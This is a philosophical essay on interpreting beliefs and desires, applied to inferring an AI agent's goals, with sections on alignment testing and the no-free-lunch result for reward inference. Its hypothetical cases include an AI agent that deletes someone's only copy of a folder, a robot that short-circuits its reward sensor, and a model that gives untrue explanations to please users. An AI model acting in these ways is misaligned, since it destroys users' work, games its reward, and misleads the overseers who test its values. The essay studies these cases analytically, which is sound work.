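Neither principle is enough alone, because Charity doesn't depend on what Karl does and Rationalization is too easy to satisfy. Elliott discusses the philosopher Robert Williams's example of an imaginary agent who is always certain that she can do only one thing, which is whatever she actually does. Her action is trivially the best option she thinks she has, whatever she wants. Rationalization can therefore never rule out interpreting anyone this way, but Charity usually can, because normal experience wouldn't lead a reasonable person to such a belief.

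For the folder, the two principles conflict. If the agent has taken in the evidence that makes "duplicate" 10% likely, an observer following Charity assigns it a credence of 0.1. Most people would also mind destroying somebody's only copy more than they would enjoy clearing out a duplicate, so values like 1 and −5 are more charitable than values like 9 and −0.56. But an agent with that credence and those values would expect −4.4 from deleting the folder, and would keep it. Since the agent deleted it, the observer has to give up the reasonable belief (the mistaken reading), give up the reasonable values (the careless reading), or keep both and treat the deletion as a slip, which gives up Rationalization.

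Lewis expected cases like this. When no interpretation satisfies every constraint, several compromises may be equally good, and the truth about what the agent wants is then itself indeterminate. He suggests the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. But he refused to accept that two different interpretations of a person's beliefs and desires could both satisfy all the constraints perfectly. If somebody proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

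### Evidence the agent never received

The 1974 version of Rationalization concerns only what Karl actually does. Lewis published a stronger version in 1983, which Elliott sets out in detail. An interpretation is now a pair (P, U). P assigns a probability to every possible world, meaning every complete way things might be, and represents how the agent would form beliefs in response to evidence. U gives each world a number representing the agent's basic values. After evidence e, the agent's credences are P conditioned on e, and the expected utility of a behaviour b is

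EU(b after e) = Σ P(w | e and b) × U(w)

where the sum is over all worlds w. P and U fit the agent if, for every possible stream of evidence e, the agent would respond to e with a behaviour whose expected utility after e is at least as high as that of any alternative. The pair therefore has to account for everything the agent would have done if it had seen different things, as well as what it did.

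Elliott explains why this matters with a diagram of Karl's possible states. Karl begins in S₀. Evidence e₁ would put him in S₁, where he would do b₁, and evidence e₂ would put him in S₂, where he would do b₂. He actually receives e₁. From S₁, further evidence e₃ or e₄ would lead to S₃ or S₄, each with its own behaviour.

An observer who applied the two 1974 principles separately would interpret S₁ using only e₁ and b₁. Under the 1983 version, the beliefs in S₁ must also make sense of what Karl would do next after e₃ or e₄. They must result from updating his S₀ beliefs on e₁, and the same S₀ beliefs, updated on e₂ instead, must make sense of b₂. What Karl would have done in a situation that never arose is therefore evidence of what he believes now. Elliott gives the example of a fear of clowns, which Karl can have even if no circus ever comes to town, because part of having it is that he would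 run away if he saw a clown.

In the folder example, suppose that half the folders on the disk are duplicates and that a log shows which folders have been edited recently. Of the folders that are the only copy, 90% have recent edits, compared with 10% of the duplicates. A recent edit therefore lowers the probability that a folder is a duplicate from 0.5 to 0.1, and no recent edit raises it to 0.9. The folder the agent deletes has a recent edit.

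At least three interpretations explain the deletion. The agent may be careless. It may have ordinary values but misread the log, perhaps because it thinks the new date is the date of the copy. Or it may have ordinary values and read the log correctly, but have started with odds of 81 to 1 that any given folder is a duplicate.

| | Careless | Misreads the log | Expects duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
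| Utility of deleting a duplicate | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Utility of deleting the only copy | −0.56 | −5 | −5 |
| Credence in "duplicate" before seeing the log | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.988 |
| Credence after a recent edit | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| What it does | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |
| Credence after no recent edit | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.999 |
| What it does | Deletes | Keeps | Deletes |

If the log had shown no recent edit to this folder, an agent that misreads the log would have kept the folder, because its expected utility for deleting it would have been −4.4. Under the other two interpretations, the agent would have deleted it. The agent never saw such a log for this folder, but if the observer can find out what it would have done, perhaps by looking at how it treats similar folders, he can either rule out the misreading or show that something like it is happening.

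No log entry would distinguish the careless agent from the one that expects duplicates, because both keep a folder only if the evidence is more than about 16 times as common among only copies as among duplicates. The product identity also applies here, since the two agents agree on how likely each piece of evidence is for an only copy and for a duplicate.

Lewis thought that fit would often leave ties of this kind, and he added principles of humanity to break them. These restrict which values and starting beliefs an observer may assign. According to Elliott, Lewis gave a basic craving for a saucer of mud as an example of an unintelligible desire. An interpretation is also bad if it has someone start out thinking that the world probably works in bizarre ways, or if it gives him a contrived desire, such as for a long life unless he was born on a Monday. Fit takes priority, and the principles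 of humanity are mainly used to choose among interpretations that fit equally well.

### How the view handles a false belief

Without an explanation, odds of 81 to 1 are as strange as the careless agent's values, but the agent's history may explain them. Suppose it has spent a month clearing a backup server on which 81 of every 82 folders were duplicates. It could have looked up the proportion on the new disk, but nothing prompted it to, and it didn't. A reasonable person with the same experience would also have expected duplicates and had a credence of 0.9 after seeing the recent edit. The evidence the agent had seen supported that credence, although all the evidence available to it supported 0.1.

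We can now explain the agent's behaviour as a mistake by assuming only ordinary values and ordinary learning. Carelessness has become a worse explanation, because it requires that the agent ignored a month of experience as well as caring little about people's work. Charity therefore favours the false belief, for much the same reason that Dennett accepts the snake on the stool.

A different history would support a different conclusion. If the agent had read before it started that half the folders on the disk were duplicates, nothing would explain its odds of 81 to 1, and the observer would again have to weigh a strange belief against strange values. If its training had rewarded it for every gigabyte it freed and never penalised it for a lost file, its carelessness would be no harder to explain than Karl's taste for raw eel. On this view, the observer should favour whichever explanation the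 agent's past makes more reasonable, without presuming that harmful acts are innocent.

The observer can also ask what the agent would have done after a different month. If duplicates had made up only half of the earlier server, an agent that learns from experience would have started with even odds and kept the folder, while an agent that is careless whatever its history would still have deleted it. Fit alone still doesn't settle what the agent wants, because another pair of beliefs and values also fits. In that pair, the beliefs ignore the earlier server, and the basic values give other people's work less weight if the agent once worked among duplicates.

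An interpreter who follows Humanity has to reject this last pair as contrived. In Lewis's model, U stays the same throughout the agent's life, so the dependence on history has to be part of the agent's basic values, much like the exception for people born on a Monday. Yet people do become careless through habit, and a month of deleting things safely might have that effect. Elliott reports that Lewis listed the omission of changes in basic desires among his model's "dire" oversimplifications. The model gives little help to an observer who suspects that experience has changed the agent's values and not only its beliefs.

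### People who reason badly

All of this assumes that the agent is fairly rational, and psychologists have collected much evidence that people often aren't. *Rationality and Charity* (Thagard and Nisbett, 1983) reviews some of it. In one experiment, people thought that an unusual proportion of male births was no more likely at a hospital with 15 births a day than at one with 45, although small samples vary more. In another, people read about an especially squalid case of life on welfare and came to think worse of welfare recipients in general. The effect was just as large when the researchers said the case was highly atypical.

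Thagard and Nisbett distinguish five strengths of charity. The weakest is not to assume in advance that people are irrational, and the strongest is never to interpret them as irrational. They defend the middle one, which allows an observer to call people irrational only if he has an empirically justified account of what they are doing instead of reasoning correctly. Anything stronger, they argue, stops us from discovering how people think. It can also lead us to misinterpret what they say. For example, Hegel meant to challenge the law of non-contradiction when he wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment, so a translator who removed the contradiction would get him wrong.

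Thagard and Nisbett argue that many beliefs and desires lie behind any choice, so an observer who refuses to find a mistake can nearly always find a desire that would justify what the agent did. When people bet badly in experiments, for example, some critics reply that the bettors were maximising their amusement or self-esteem. Thagard and Nisbett allow that this may be true, but they see no reason to accept it without independent evidence.

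Thagard and Nisbett also worry about how we judge one another. The psychologist Robyn Dawes had noted that Western theories of personality treat reason as going wrong only when the passions disturb it. Thagard and Nisbett argue that people who believe this will tend to blame selfish motives when others harm them, because they have ruled out an intellectual failure. So if we are too charitable about an agent's reasoning, we tend to be uncharitable about its values. An observer who insisted that the agent with the folder must have read the log correctly would rule out the misreading in the table, and might call the agent careless for that reason alone.

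Lewis replies that common-sense psychology credits us only with near-enough rationality, which makes us more rational than not and leaves room for error. Elliott quotes a 1994 paper in which Lewis calls our rationality "very imperfect" and adds that ordinary people know this too. Lewis considered the mathematics of P and U an idealisation, since no real person could store or process so much information. We take short cuts and hope that they don't mislead us too badly. Some commentators, including Siantonas, describe Lewis as maximising the agent's rationality. Elliott calls this a myth and points out that Lewis warned against interpretations that make people too rational.

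Ludwig adds that experiments on bad reasoning depend on interpreting their subjects as mostly reasonable. In one well-known task, people see four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to turn over as few cards as possible to check whether every card with a vowel has an odd number on the back. The correct cards are E and 4, but many people choose E and 5. The experimenter can call this an error only by assuming that they can read the cards, understand the instructions and want to follow them. Some may also have taken the rule to mean that odd numbers go only with vowels, in which case turning over the 5 makes sense.

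Stephen Stich proposed a different limit in a passage that Thagard and Nisbett quote. He argues that when we describe someone in terms of beliefs and desires, we presuppose that they are like us in relevant ways, and that only errors we cannot imagine making ourselves undermine the description. We can easily imagine making the mistake about hospitals, so it doesn't undermine the description. Like Grandy's principle, this replaces the standard of rationality with similarity to the interpreter, which is harder to apply to minds unlike our own.

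Stich later argued that there is no fixed set of inferences that every thinker must accept, because we can imagine people who find our hard inferences easy and our easy ones hard. Ludwig doubts that this imagined case is coherent, because someone who could not follow the simplest inferences involving a concept would not have the concept, so we could not credit them with difficult inferences that use it.

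Near-enough rationality answers the objection that people are too irrational to interpret, but it weakens the constraint that was supposed to separate goals from mistakes. If agents can make ordinary errors, the observer has to consider again that the agent believed the folder was probably the only copy, cared about the loss and deleted it anyway. How often agents slip in this way, or misread a log, is an empirical question. Common sense gives a rough answer for people because we know so many of them. For less familiar agents, Thagard and Nisbett's middle principle is the safer guide. An observer who says that the agent misread the log should be able to point to other logs it misread, including cases where the error led it to keep folders that were obviously duplicates.

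## Where charity may fail to decide: bizarre interpretations and unfamiliar minds

Lewis admitted that several interpretations can fit a person's behaviour equally well, and he relied on further principles to choose between them. Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, develops an argument that Lewis sketched in 1984. If the argument succeeds, even an ordinary person's beliefs about the wider world are indeterminate.

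### The bubble puzzle

Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw, out of his reach. He hits the near end so that the notes fly up and he can catch them. On the sensible interpretation, he believes that he lives in a normal world, wants to be rich in it, and expects hitting the seesaw to make him rich.

On a rival interpretation, Karl believes that things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him. Beyond this bubble, the world is utterly different and may even be a void. He wants to be rich in a world like that, and doesn't care whether he is rich or poor in a normal one. This interpretation makes hitting the seesaw just as sensible.

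Williams shows that the trick works for everything Karl does. Williams sorts the possible worlds into cells, putting two worlds in the same cell if no evidence Karl could receive and no action he could take would distinguish them. A normal world shares a cell with its bubble twin, which copies everything that affects Karl's senses and everything he does. In Jeffrey's theory, an act's desirability is then an average of the cells' desirabilities, weighted by how probable each cell is if Karl does the act.

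Karl's choices depend only on each cell's total probability and average value, so an interpreter can rearrange the credences and values inside a cell without changing any choice, as long as that total and average stay the same. Suppose that in one cell Karl gives the normal world a credence of 0.49 and a value of 10, and gives its bubble twin a credence of 0.01 and a value of 0. The cell has a probability of 0.5 and an average value of (0.49 × 10 + 0.01 × 0) / 0.5 = 9.8. If we swap the two worlds' credences and values, the bubble twin gets the credence of 0.49 and the value of 10, but the cell's probability and average value stay the same. If we make a similar swap in every cell, we get an interpretation in which Karl is almost certain that he lives in a bubble but still makes all the same choices.

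New evidence doesn't help to decide between the interpretations. It only eliminates whole cells, so the worlds inside each surviving cell keep their relative probabilities. Two interpretations that agree about every cell beforehand therefore agree afterwards. This is true of any evidence Karl might have received, so even Lewis's 1983 version of fit, which covers what Karl would have done in other circumstances, cannot rule out the bubble interpretation.

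If both interpretations were equally correct, there would be no fact about whether Karl thinks about distant stars or only about a world that looks as if it had them. Williams finds this unbelievable, as Lewis did, and concludes that the theory needs another constraint.

### What the argument assumes

The argument needs limits on what Karl can observe and do. For example, nobody can choose whether a fly on Alpha Centauri dies. The size of the bubble depends on where we draw these limits. If looking at a star gives Karl evidence about the star itself, the bubble has to include the star, but if it gives him evidence only about patches of light, the bubble can shrink to Karl himself. One might object that God could offer Karl a choice about anything, but Williams replies that Karl's immediate action would still be to tell God what he wants.

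The argument also assumes that Karl updates on evidence in the Bayesian way. Williams extends it to cases where experience makes something more probable without making it certain. An exception would arise if some experience, such as hearing a friend's testimony, directly set Karl's credence that he lives in a bubble, because the two kinds of world would then fall into different cells.

The choice of decision theory matters more. Jeffrey's theory is evidential, meaning that it judges an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. Causal decision theory instead judges an act by what it would bring about, given background conditions that the agent cannot affect. Suppose Karl can announce a progressive tax. He gives a credence of 0.49 to each of two normal worlds, one where he makes the announcement (worth 10) and one where he doesn't (worth 0). He gives 0.01 to each of two similar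 worlds with hellfire outside the bubble, both worth −100. (Williams prints 0.48 for the normal worlds, but his totals require 0.49.)

On the causal theory, the announcement has an expected utility of 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−100) = 7.8. If we swap the credences and values of the two worlds where he makes it, the hellfire background becomes as likely as the normal one, and the expected utility falls to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45. Lewis's sketch relied on swaps like this, so it fails on the causal theory, which he accepted. But the puzzle returns if we swap the whole backgrounds, giving the hellfire background every credence and value that belonged to the normal one and vice versa, because every act then keeps its causal expected utility.

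The last assumption is that an interpretation only has to make Karl's behaviour sensible in light of his evidence. Lewis and Williams both reject this, but they add different requirements.

### Natural contents or good reasons

Lewis held that some contents are more eligible than others to be what a person believes or wants. The standard example of an ineligible one uses the invented word "grue", which applies to things that people examine before a certain date and find green, and to all other things if they are blue. Someone who has seen only green emeralds should expect the next one to be green, not grue. Lewis ranked properties by how natural they are, which depends roughly on how long their definitions must be in the terms of fundamental physics.

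Williams observes that philosophers have mostly applied this idea to the meanings of words, and that it is hard to extend to thoughts unless thoughts, like sentences, have parts. Elliott considers naturalness only one of Lewis's principles, and not an essential one. Lewis also limited which hypotheses a person can find plausible before seeing any evidence, which seems to exclude the bubble more directly.

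Appealing to natural contents doesn't help us choose between the two readings of the folder's deletion, because both use the same contents, "duplicate" and "only copy", and differ only in the numbers attached to them.

Williams's own repair, in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021), a summary of his book of that name, is to count as correct the interpretation that makes the agent most rational. This includes both structural rationality, which means having consistent beliefs and choosing suitable means to one's ends, and substantive rationality, which means believing and acting as one has reason to. Karl in his bubble is structurally rational, but nothing he has experienced gives him a reason to think that the world's regularities stop a few hundred miles away.

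This also explains why natural contents are usually the right ones. Williams (2021) argues in *Reply to Critics* that bizarre properties cannot feature in good explanations, so a person who thought in terms of them would respond badly to evidence. Lewis's preference for natural contents then follows from a demand for rationality and needn't be a separate rule.

Pautz, in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, illustrates the repair with Sally, a prehistoric human who steps aside to dodge a rock. She may think it is coming towards her and not want it to hit her. Or she may think it is flying away, want it to hit her, and believe that stepping aside will magically bring it back. Both interpretations explain the step, but the second gives her two beliefs and a desire that she has no reason to have.

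An interpreter can attribute false beliefs to an agent and still treat it as substantively rational. Imogen Dickie imagines a world where a demon with a tennis racket hits balls around on a whim. Sally happens to see only red ones turn upwards, and concludes that all red balls turn upwards. Dickie doubts that Williams can explain why Sally is thinking about redness, since redness explains nothing in that world. Williams replies that Sally has reasoned well from biased data, and that a good explanation doesn't have to be true.

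### Objections to the repairs

Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, thinks Williams can resolve much of the puzzle without appealing to good reasons. Williams already assumes that perception has content before any interpretation begins. If Sally can see that two things are a metre apart, Chalmers argues, she can take the concept of a metre from perception and use it to think about an object 200 metres away, even though her bubble ends at 100 metres.

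Chalmers also doubts that morality or good inductive reasoning helps to determine what an agent thinks. We can easily imagine and interpret a completely amoral agent, and we have only slightly more trouble with one that refuses to learn from experience. We have much more trouble imagining an agent that rejects simple deductions or acts against its own ends. If he is right, an agent that cares little about people's files is no harder to interpret than one that cares a lot, so the interpretation of the folder example on which the agent cares little is not defective.

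Pautz's objection concerns desires. Williams explains in some detail what gives Sally reasons for her beliefs, but says less about what makes it reasonable to want something for its own sake. Pautz suggests that conscious experience could explain this, since pain seems to give anyone who feels it a reason to want it to stop.

In a symposium on the book, Pautz (2021) also criticises Williams's requirement that each belief correspond to a distinct inner state. Williams wanted to exclude "Blockhead", an imaginary robot that behaves like a person by looking up every response in a giant table. Pautz replies that the requirement would also exclude a creature with our experiences and behaviour whose brain was a network that didn't divide into separate belief states. Williams accepts that his account needs revision here but still denies that a creature run by a lookup table could have our beliefs,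 however rich its experiences.

*Radical Interpretation and The Aggregation Problem* (Hattiangadi, 2020) objects to the idea of balancing principles against one another. As Elliott describes Hattiangadi's model, each principle is a voter that ranks the candidate interpretations, and the correct interpretation is the one that best satisfies all the voters. She argues against Lewis that such rankings are difficult to combine. In the folder example, if reasonable beliefs, reasonable values and sensible actions each had one voter, the careless reading, the mistaken reading and the slip would tie, because each violates exactly one principle.

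Elliott replies that Lewis's principles were never independent criteria, because the principle of fit already connects evidence, beliefs, desires and behaviour, and the principle of humanity mostly breaks ties. This probably eliminates the slip, but breaking ties still requires comparing strange values with strange starting beliefs, and Lewis gave no rule for weighing one against the other.

In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that interpreters who rely on representation theorems face a trilemma. A theorem may leave the agent's beliefs undetermined, as Jeffrey's does. It may add conditions strong enough to settle them, but real people don't meet those conditions. Or it may add further data about what the agent thinks, which the interpreter cannot obtain from physical facts alone. Elliott replies that Lewis's theory never rested on these theorems,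 but someone inferring an AI agent's goals from its choices cannot use that reply.

### What an AI's evidence is

To apply charity about beliefs, an interpreter must work out what an agent's evidence supports. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that this requires knowing what the evidence means to the agent and what the agent thought likely beforehand. Most current AI agents are built on language models, whose evidence could include their training data, the prompt that sets the task, and the results their tools return, such as a folder's log.

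The prompt and tool results are the easiest to count as evidence. They arrive during the task, and the company can keep a complete record of them, which no one can do for a human being's evidence. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein consider an argument that models cannot respond to evidence at all, because their weights, the numbers that store what they learned in training, stay fixed while people use them. On the philosopher Grace Helton's view, this would mean that models have no real beliefs, since a real belief must be able to change in the face of strong counter-evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn within a conversation. They often perform better after seeing a few examples, in a way that resembles Bayesian inference.

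This suggests that the prompt and tool results are the agent's evidence, while training determines its starting beliefs. How we judge the folder case depends on whether we accept this division. Suppose the agent learned to expect duplicates in training rather than during a month on a backup server. Its mistake is just as understandable as before if training counts as evidence, but if only the prompt and the log count, it had no reason to start with odds of 81 to 1.

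Training is also an unusual kind of evidence. The text includes fiction and falsehoods, and developers usually then reward some responses over others. A model repeatedly rewarded for deleting folders might learn that folders are usually duplicates, or it might learn not to care whether they are. Both lessons would change the same weights. An interpreter who treats all of training as evidence therefore assumes that it changed the model's beliefs but not its values.

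The bubble is also less bizarre here. Karl has no reason to think the world ends a few hundred miles away, but developers often train and test agents in simulated environments, where nobody's work exists beyond the disk. An agent with that history might reasonably believe a real disk is another simulation. It could then read the log correctly, care about people's work, and still delete the folder. Requiring good reasons for a belief rules out the bubble for Karl but might favour it for this agent.

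### Charity about an AI's desires

Charity about desires assumes that the agent wants roughly what we want. Elliott notes that "we" means human beings here, and that Lewis would doubtless have allowed Martians different basic desires. Williams likewise says that we would need an account of alien psychology and alien rationality to interpret an alien mind, or a theory of rationality general enough to cover such a mind, and that we have neither.

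If we apply each half of charity to the folder separately, we get opposite answers:

| | Charity about beliefs alone | Charity about desires alone |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer assumes | A credence of 0.1 in "duplicate" | Utilities of 1 and −5 |
| What the deletion then implies | Clearing a duplicate matters over nine times as much to the agent as losing an only copy | The agent's credence in "duplicate" is above 5/6 |
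| Diagnosis | Careless | Mistaken |

Suppose the company is testing whether the agent's values are safe. It sees the deletion, presumes that the agent has ordinary values, concludes that it made a mistake, and reports that its values are fine. This is circular, because the company assumed its conclusion at the start. If charity led the company to consider the mistaken reading 19 times as likely as the careless one before the test, that ratio should be the same afterwards, because both readings predict the deletion equally well and the test gave no evidence for either over the other.

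A company that presumed an AI had bad values would also be reasoning in a circle. We can support the presumption that people have ordinary values with long experience of how they live and what they go on to do. We have little such experience with a new AI system, and an alignment test is meant to provide the missing information about its values.

Pautz's suggestion about conscious experience wouldn't break the circle. Nobody knows whether AI systems feel pleasure or pain. Even if they do, those feelings would give them reasons to want certain experiences for themselves, and we might learn nothing from them about how much the systems care about other people's files.

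### Which kind an AI belongs to

Lewis also interprets unusual agents by looking at others of their kind. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as storing the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in 58Cs generally. If the state does something else in one defective calculator, we still say that calculator has the number in the register. Similarly, Karl might desire fame, even though nothing about him taken alone suggests it, because he is in the state that amounts to a desire for fame in most people.

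An AI agent could belong to several kinds, including copies of the same model, the developer's whole family of models, and language models in general. Copies with the same weights are most like the calculators. But a fault that arises in training appears in every copy, so there is no majority of working copies to show what the state normally does. If we choose the wider family, an agent that deletes people's work might count as wanting to protect it, because the same state leads other models to keep files.

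Lewis accepted that it may be unclear which kind is relevant. If different kinds give conflicting interpretations, he held, the agent's attitudes are to that extent indeterminate. He also thought that humans might differ so much in their "hardware" that Karl's kind would contain only Karl and versions of him in other possible circumstances. The same could be true of an AI model with an unusual design.

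Pautz gives an example that counts against relying too much on what is typical, though he aims it at Williams. Whenever Sally has seen a lion, a certain brain state has arisen and made her flee. One day a pebble causes the same state, and she reaches for the pebble. If the state keeps its usual interpretation, she secretly believes for a moment that there is a lion in front of her, although nothing in her experience or behaviour fits this. Pautz finds that absurd. The company has a practical reason to make a similar complaint, since it needs to know what this agent will do with the next folder, regardless of what similar agents normally do.

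### Whether language models have beliefs and desires

All of this assumes that an AI agent has attitudes to interpret. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world because the models' internal states carry information about it and affect what they write, and because training selects for states that do this well. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, then worked out from its internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

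Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether these representations amount to beliefs and whether models also have desires. Coding agents make plans, test their work and try again when something fails, which is easy to describe in terms of goals. But users set those goals, each session typically starts afresh, and training may produce only shallow habits that vary with the prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this the most serious objection to attributing desires to models, because a small change in wording can change what a model seems to want.

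They offer two possible replies. Each session might create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, in which case a company that tested Monday's agent would learn little about Tuesday's. Or a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied behaviour. The model would then sometimes say things it doesn't believe, possibly including its explanation for deleting a folder.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, take the opposite view. They argue that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if their producer has suitable intentions. For example, "a bat is stuck in the window" has a meaning only if the speaker has either the animal or the sports equipment in mind. These intentions can be implicit, but they deny that language models have even implicit ones. A model breaks text into fragments, converts them to numbers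 and learns which fragments tend to follow which. The same design can process protein sequences or brain scans, and they see nothing in the model that indicates which kind of data it is processing. They say we read meaning into its output, as we might with an ant's trail that happened to spell out a sentence.

Their claim that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whichever meaning is relevant is true only of the initial encoding. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the network then revises that encoding in light of the surrounding words. The objection that a model has no contact with bats is harder to answer. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a capable model could form hypotheses about what produced the text it sees, much as scientists infer things they cannot observe. They cite experiments in which models trained on the output of a hidden process developed internal states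 that matched the best available beliefs about that process.

Others appeal to the community from which a model learns its words. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that someone who has read only one false claim about the mathematician Peano can still use his name to refer to him, and that a model could do the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that someone who picks up a name from others must intend to use it as they do, and they think a model cannot have this intention. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued more directly in 2025 that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would presumably reject that premise, since they think a model's output is not literally an answer.

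If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the agent was not literally mistaken or careless. But the two readings would still make different predictions, because better records would have saved the folder on the "mistaken" reading but not on the "careless" one.

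## The no-free-lunch argument that behaviour rules out no goal

The accounts so far assume that an agent's actions at least roughly suit its beliefs and desires. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They consider an observer who knows exactly what an agent would do in every situation, but not how it gets from its goals to its actions, and they prove that every goal is compatible with what the observer knows. They call this a no-free-lunch result, a name computer scientists use for proofs that no method can succeed without some assumption about the problem. Their paper is about human preferences, but the proof doesn't depend on the agent being human.

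### Planners and reward functions

The argument starts from an environment without rewards. The environment has a set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state and a transition function T, where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. We write π for the agent's policy and R for a candidate reward function, which here maps each state-action pair to a number from −1 to 1.

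A planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it covers all of the agent's reasoning, good or bad. One planner returns the best policy for any reward function. Another looks only one step ahead, and a third plans well but wrongly believes that every folder is a duplicate. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the agent's policy if

p(R) = π

The observer has to find the compatible pair that describes the agent correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that he already knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so he would learn nothing by watching longer. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

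To prove this, take the planner that returns π for every reward function. It returns π for R, so the planner and R are together compatible with π.

In the folder example, suppose R gives 1 for keeping the folder and −1 for deleting it. This goal is compatible with the deletion if the planner always returns "delete", and so is a goal of destroying as much work as possible. We saw earlier that a rich enough set of choices can rule out malice in an agent that maximises expected utility, for instance if it prefers a script that spares people's only copies. That inference fails here because the agent's planner might pick whatever the agent likes least.

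The theorem also shows that if a planner can produce a policy at all, some reward function makes it do so. An observer who assumes the wrong planner may therefore still find a goal that fits the behaviour perfectly, and cannot tell from the fit that the planner is wrong.

More lifelike planners also lead to conflicting goals, so the problem remains even if we exclude planners that ignore their reward function, which arguably hardly count as planners. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post about the paper, considers someone who drinks a lot of coffee. He may want the coffee, or he may want to drink less of it but be unable to wake up without it. If we call some of his habits mistakes, we could also say that he makes a mistake by never trying heroin, since he would behave as if he wanted it once he had tried it. Each account pairs a different goal with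 a different kind of irrationality, and each can predict the same behaviour.

### Compatibility and evidence

The theorem shows that behaviour can't rule out any goal, but behaviour can still be evidence about goals. Similarly, a hundred heads in a row doesn't rule out a fair coin, but it is evidence that the coin is biased.

To treat the policy as evidence, the observer needs to know how probable it would be under each goal:

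P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The sum is over all planners. P(π | R, p) is 1 if p turns R into π and 0 otherwise, so P(π | R) is the total prior probability of the planners that turn R into π. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that P(π | R) is undefined until the observer assigns probabilities to planners.

Suppose there are three states and two actions, which allow 2³ = 8 policies, and the observer considers a finite list of goals. If he thinks every possible planner is equally likely, then for each goal one eighth of the planners return the observed policy. The behaviour therefore has a probability of 1/8 under every goal, and seeing it does not change how likely he thinks each goal is. If he instead thinks that agents usually choose well, he should favour the goals that the behaviour serves. But he needs some reason to think so, and he cannot get it from this agent's behaviour alone.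 The argument therefore refutes the claim that goals can be inferred from behaviour with no further assumptions. It has less force against someone with independent evidence of how the agent reasons.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the ambiguity with a joke theory of physics, in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. The two theories make the same predictions, so no observation could favour either, and nobody needs to choose between them. The choice does matter for goals, because an AI trying to satisfy someone's preferences would act very differently depending on which account of them it accepted, even if both accounts predicted the same behaviour from him.

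### How much a wrong guess could cost

Suppose an assistant follows a policy σ in order to serve the person it has observed. Its regret is the difference between the most total reward that any policy could have earned, by the person's real reward function, and what σ earns:

Reg(σ, R) = V*(R) − V(σ, R)

Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a bound on regret from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Whatever policy σ the assistant chooses,

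max Reg(σ, R) ≥ ½ × max Reg(σ′, R)

The maximum on the left is over all reward functions, and the one on the right is over all reward functions and all policies σ′. So for some goal, the assistant's regret is at least half the greatest regret that any policy could have under any goal.

The proof pairs each goal with its opposite. Under a reward function R, let M be the most any policy could earn, m the least, and V what σ earns. The regret of σ is then M − V. If we reverse the sign of every reward, the most any policy could earn becomes −m and σ earns −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2. For example, if M is 10, m is −10 and V is 4, the assistant has a regret of 6 under one goal and 14 under the other. Choosing the R with the largest M − m gives the bound.

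*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a simple case in which a person values one of two states. If the assistant doesn't know which, it can do no better in the worst case than alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value either way.

Everitt and colleagues studied agents whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot cannot determine whether the shower's reward is false, or whether the shower is really good and the reward for baking cakes is false. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought their version of the argument added little, because an unknown planner has the same role in the argument as an unknown corruption of the reward.

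The bound is also a worst case over all possible goals, including ones that nobody has, and it doesn't reflect how likely the bad goals are. Regret includes missed benefits as well as damage, so an assistant that left everything alone could have high regret without harming anyone. The bound does show that an assistant cannot guard against this ignorance by choosing a cautious policy that is nearly good enough for every possible goal.

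### Two milder ambiguities

Even when an agent makes no mistakes, many reward functions can fit its behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016) separate two reasons for this in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Amin and Singh call the first kind of ambiguity representational. Rewards, like utilities, have an arbitrary unit and zero, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states describe the same goal as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh also put the reward function that gives every state the same value in this category. Every policy is optimal under that function, so no observation can rule it out. They consider both ambiguities superficial. The choice of unit and zero is only a choice of scale, and the constant function matters only if the agent might be indifferent to everything.

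The second kind is experimental and arises when the observer has seen too few environments. Amin and Singh describe an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y that lies on the way. The observer can find out by moving the walls. In one of their mazes, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y.

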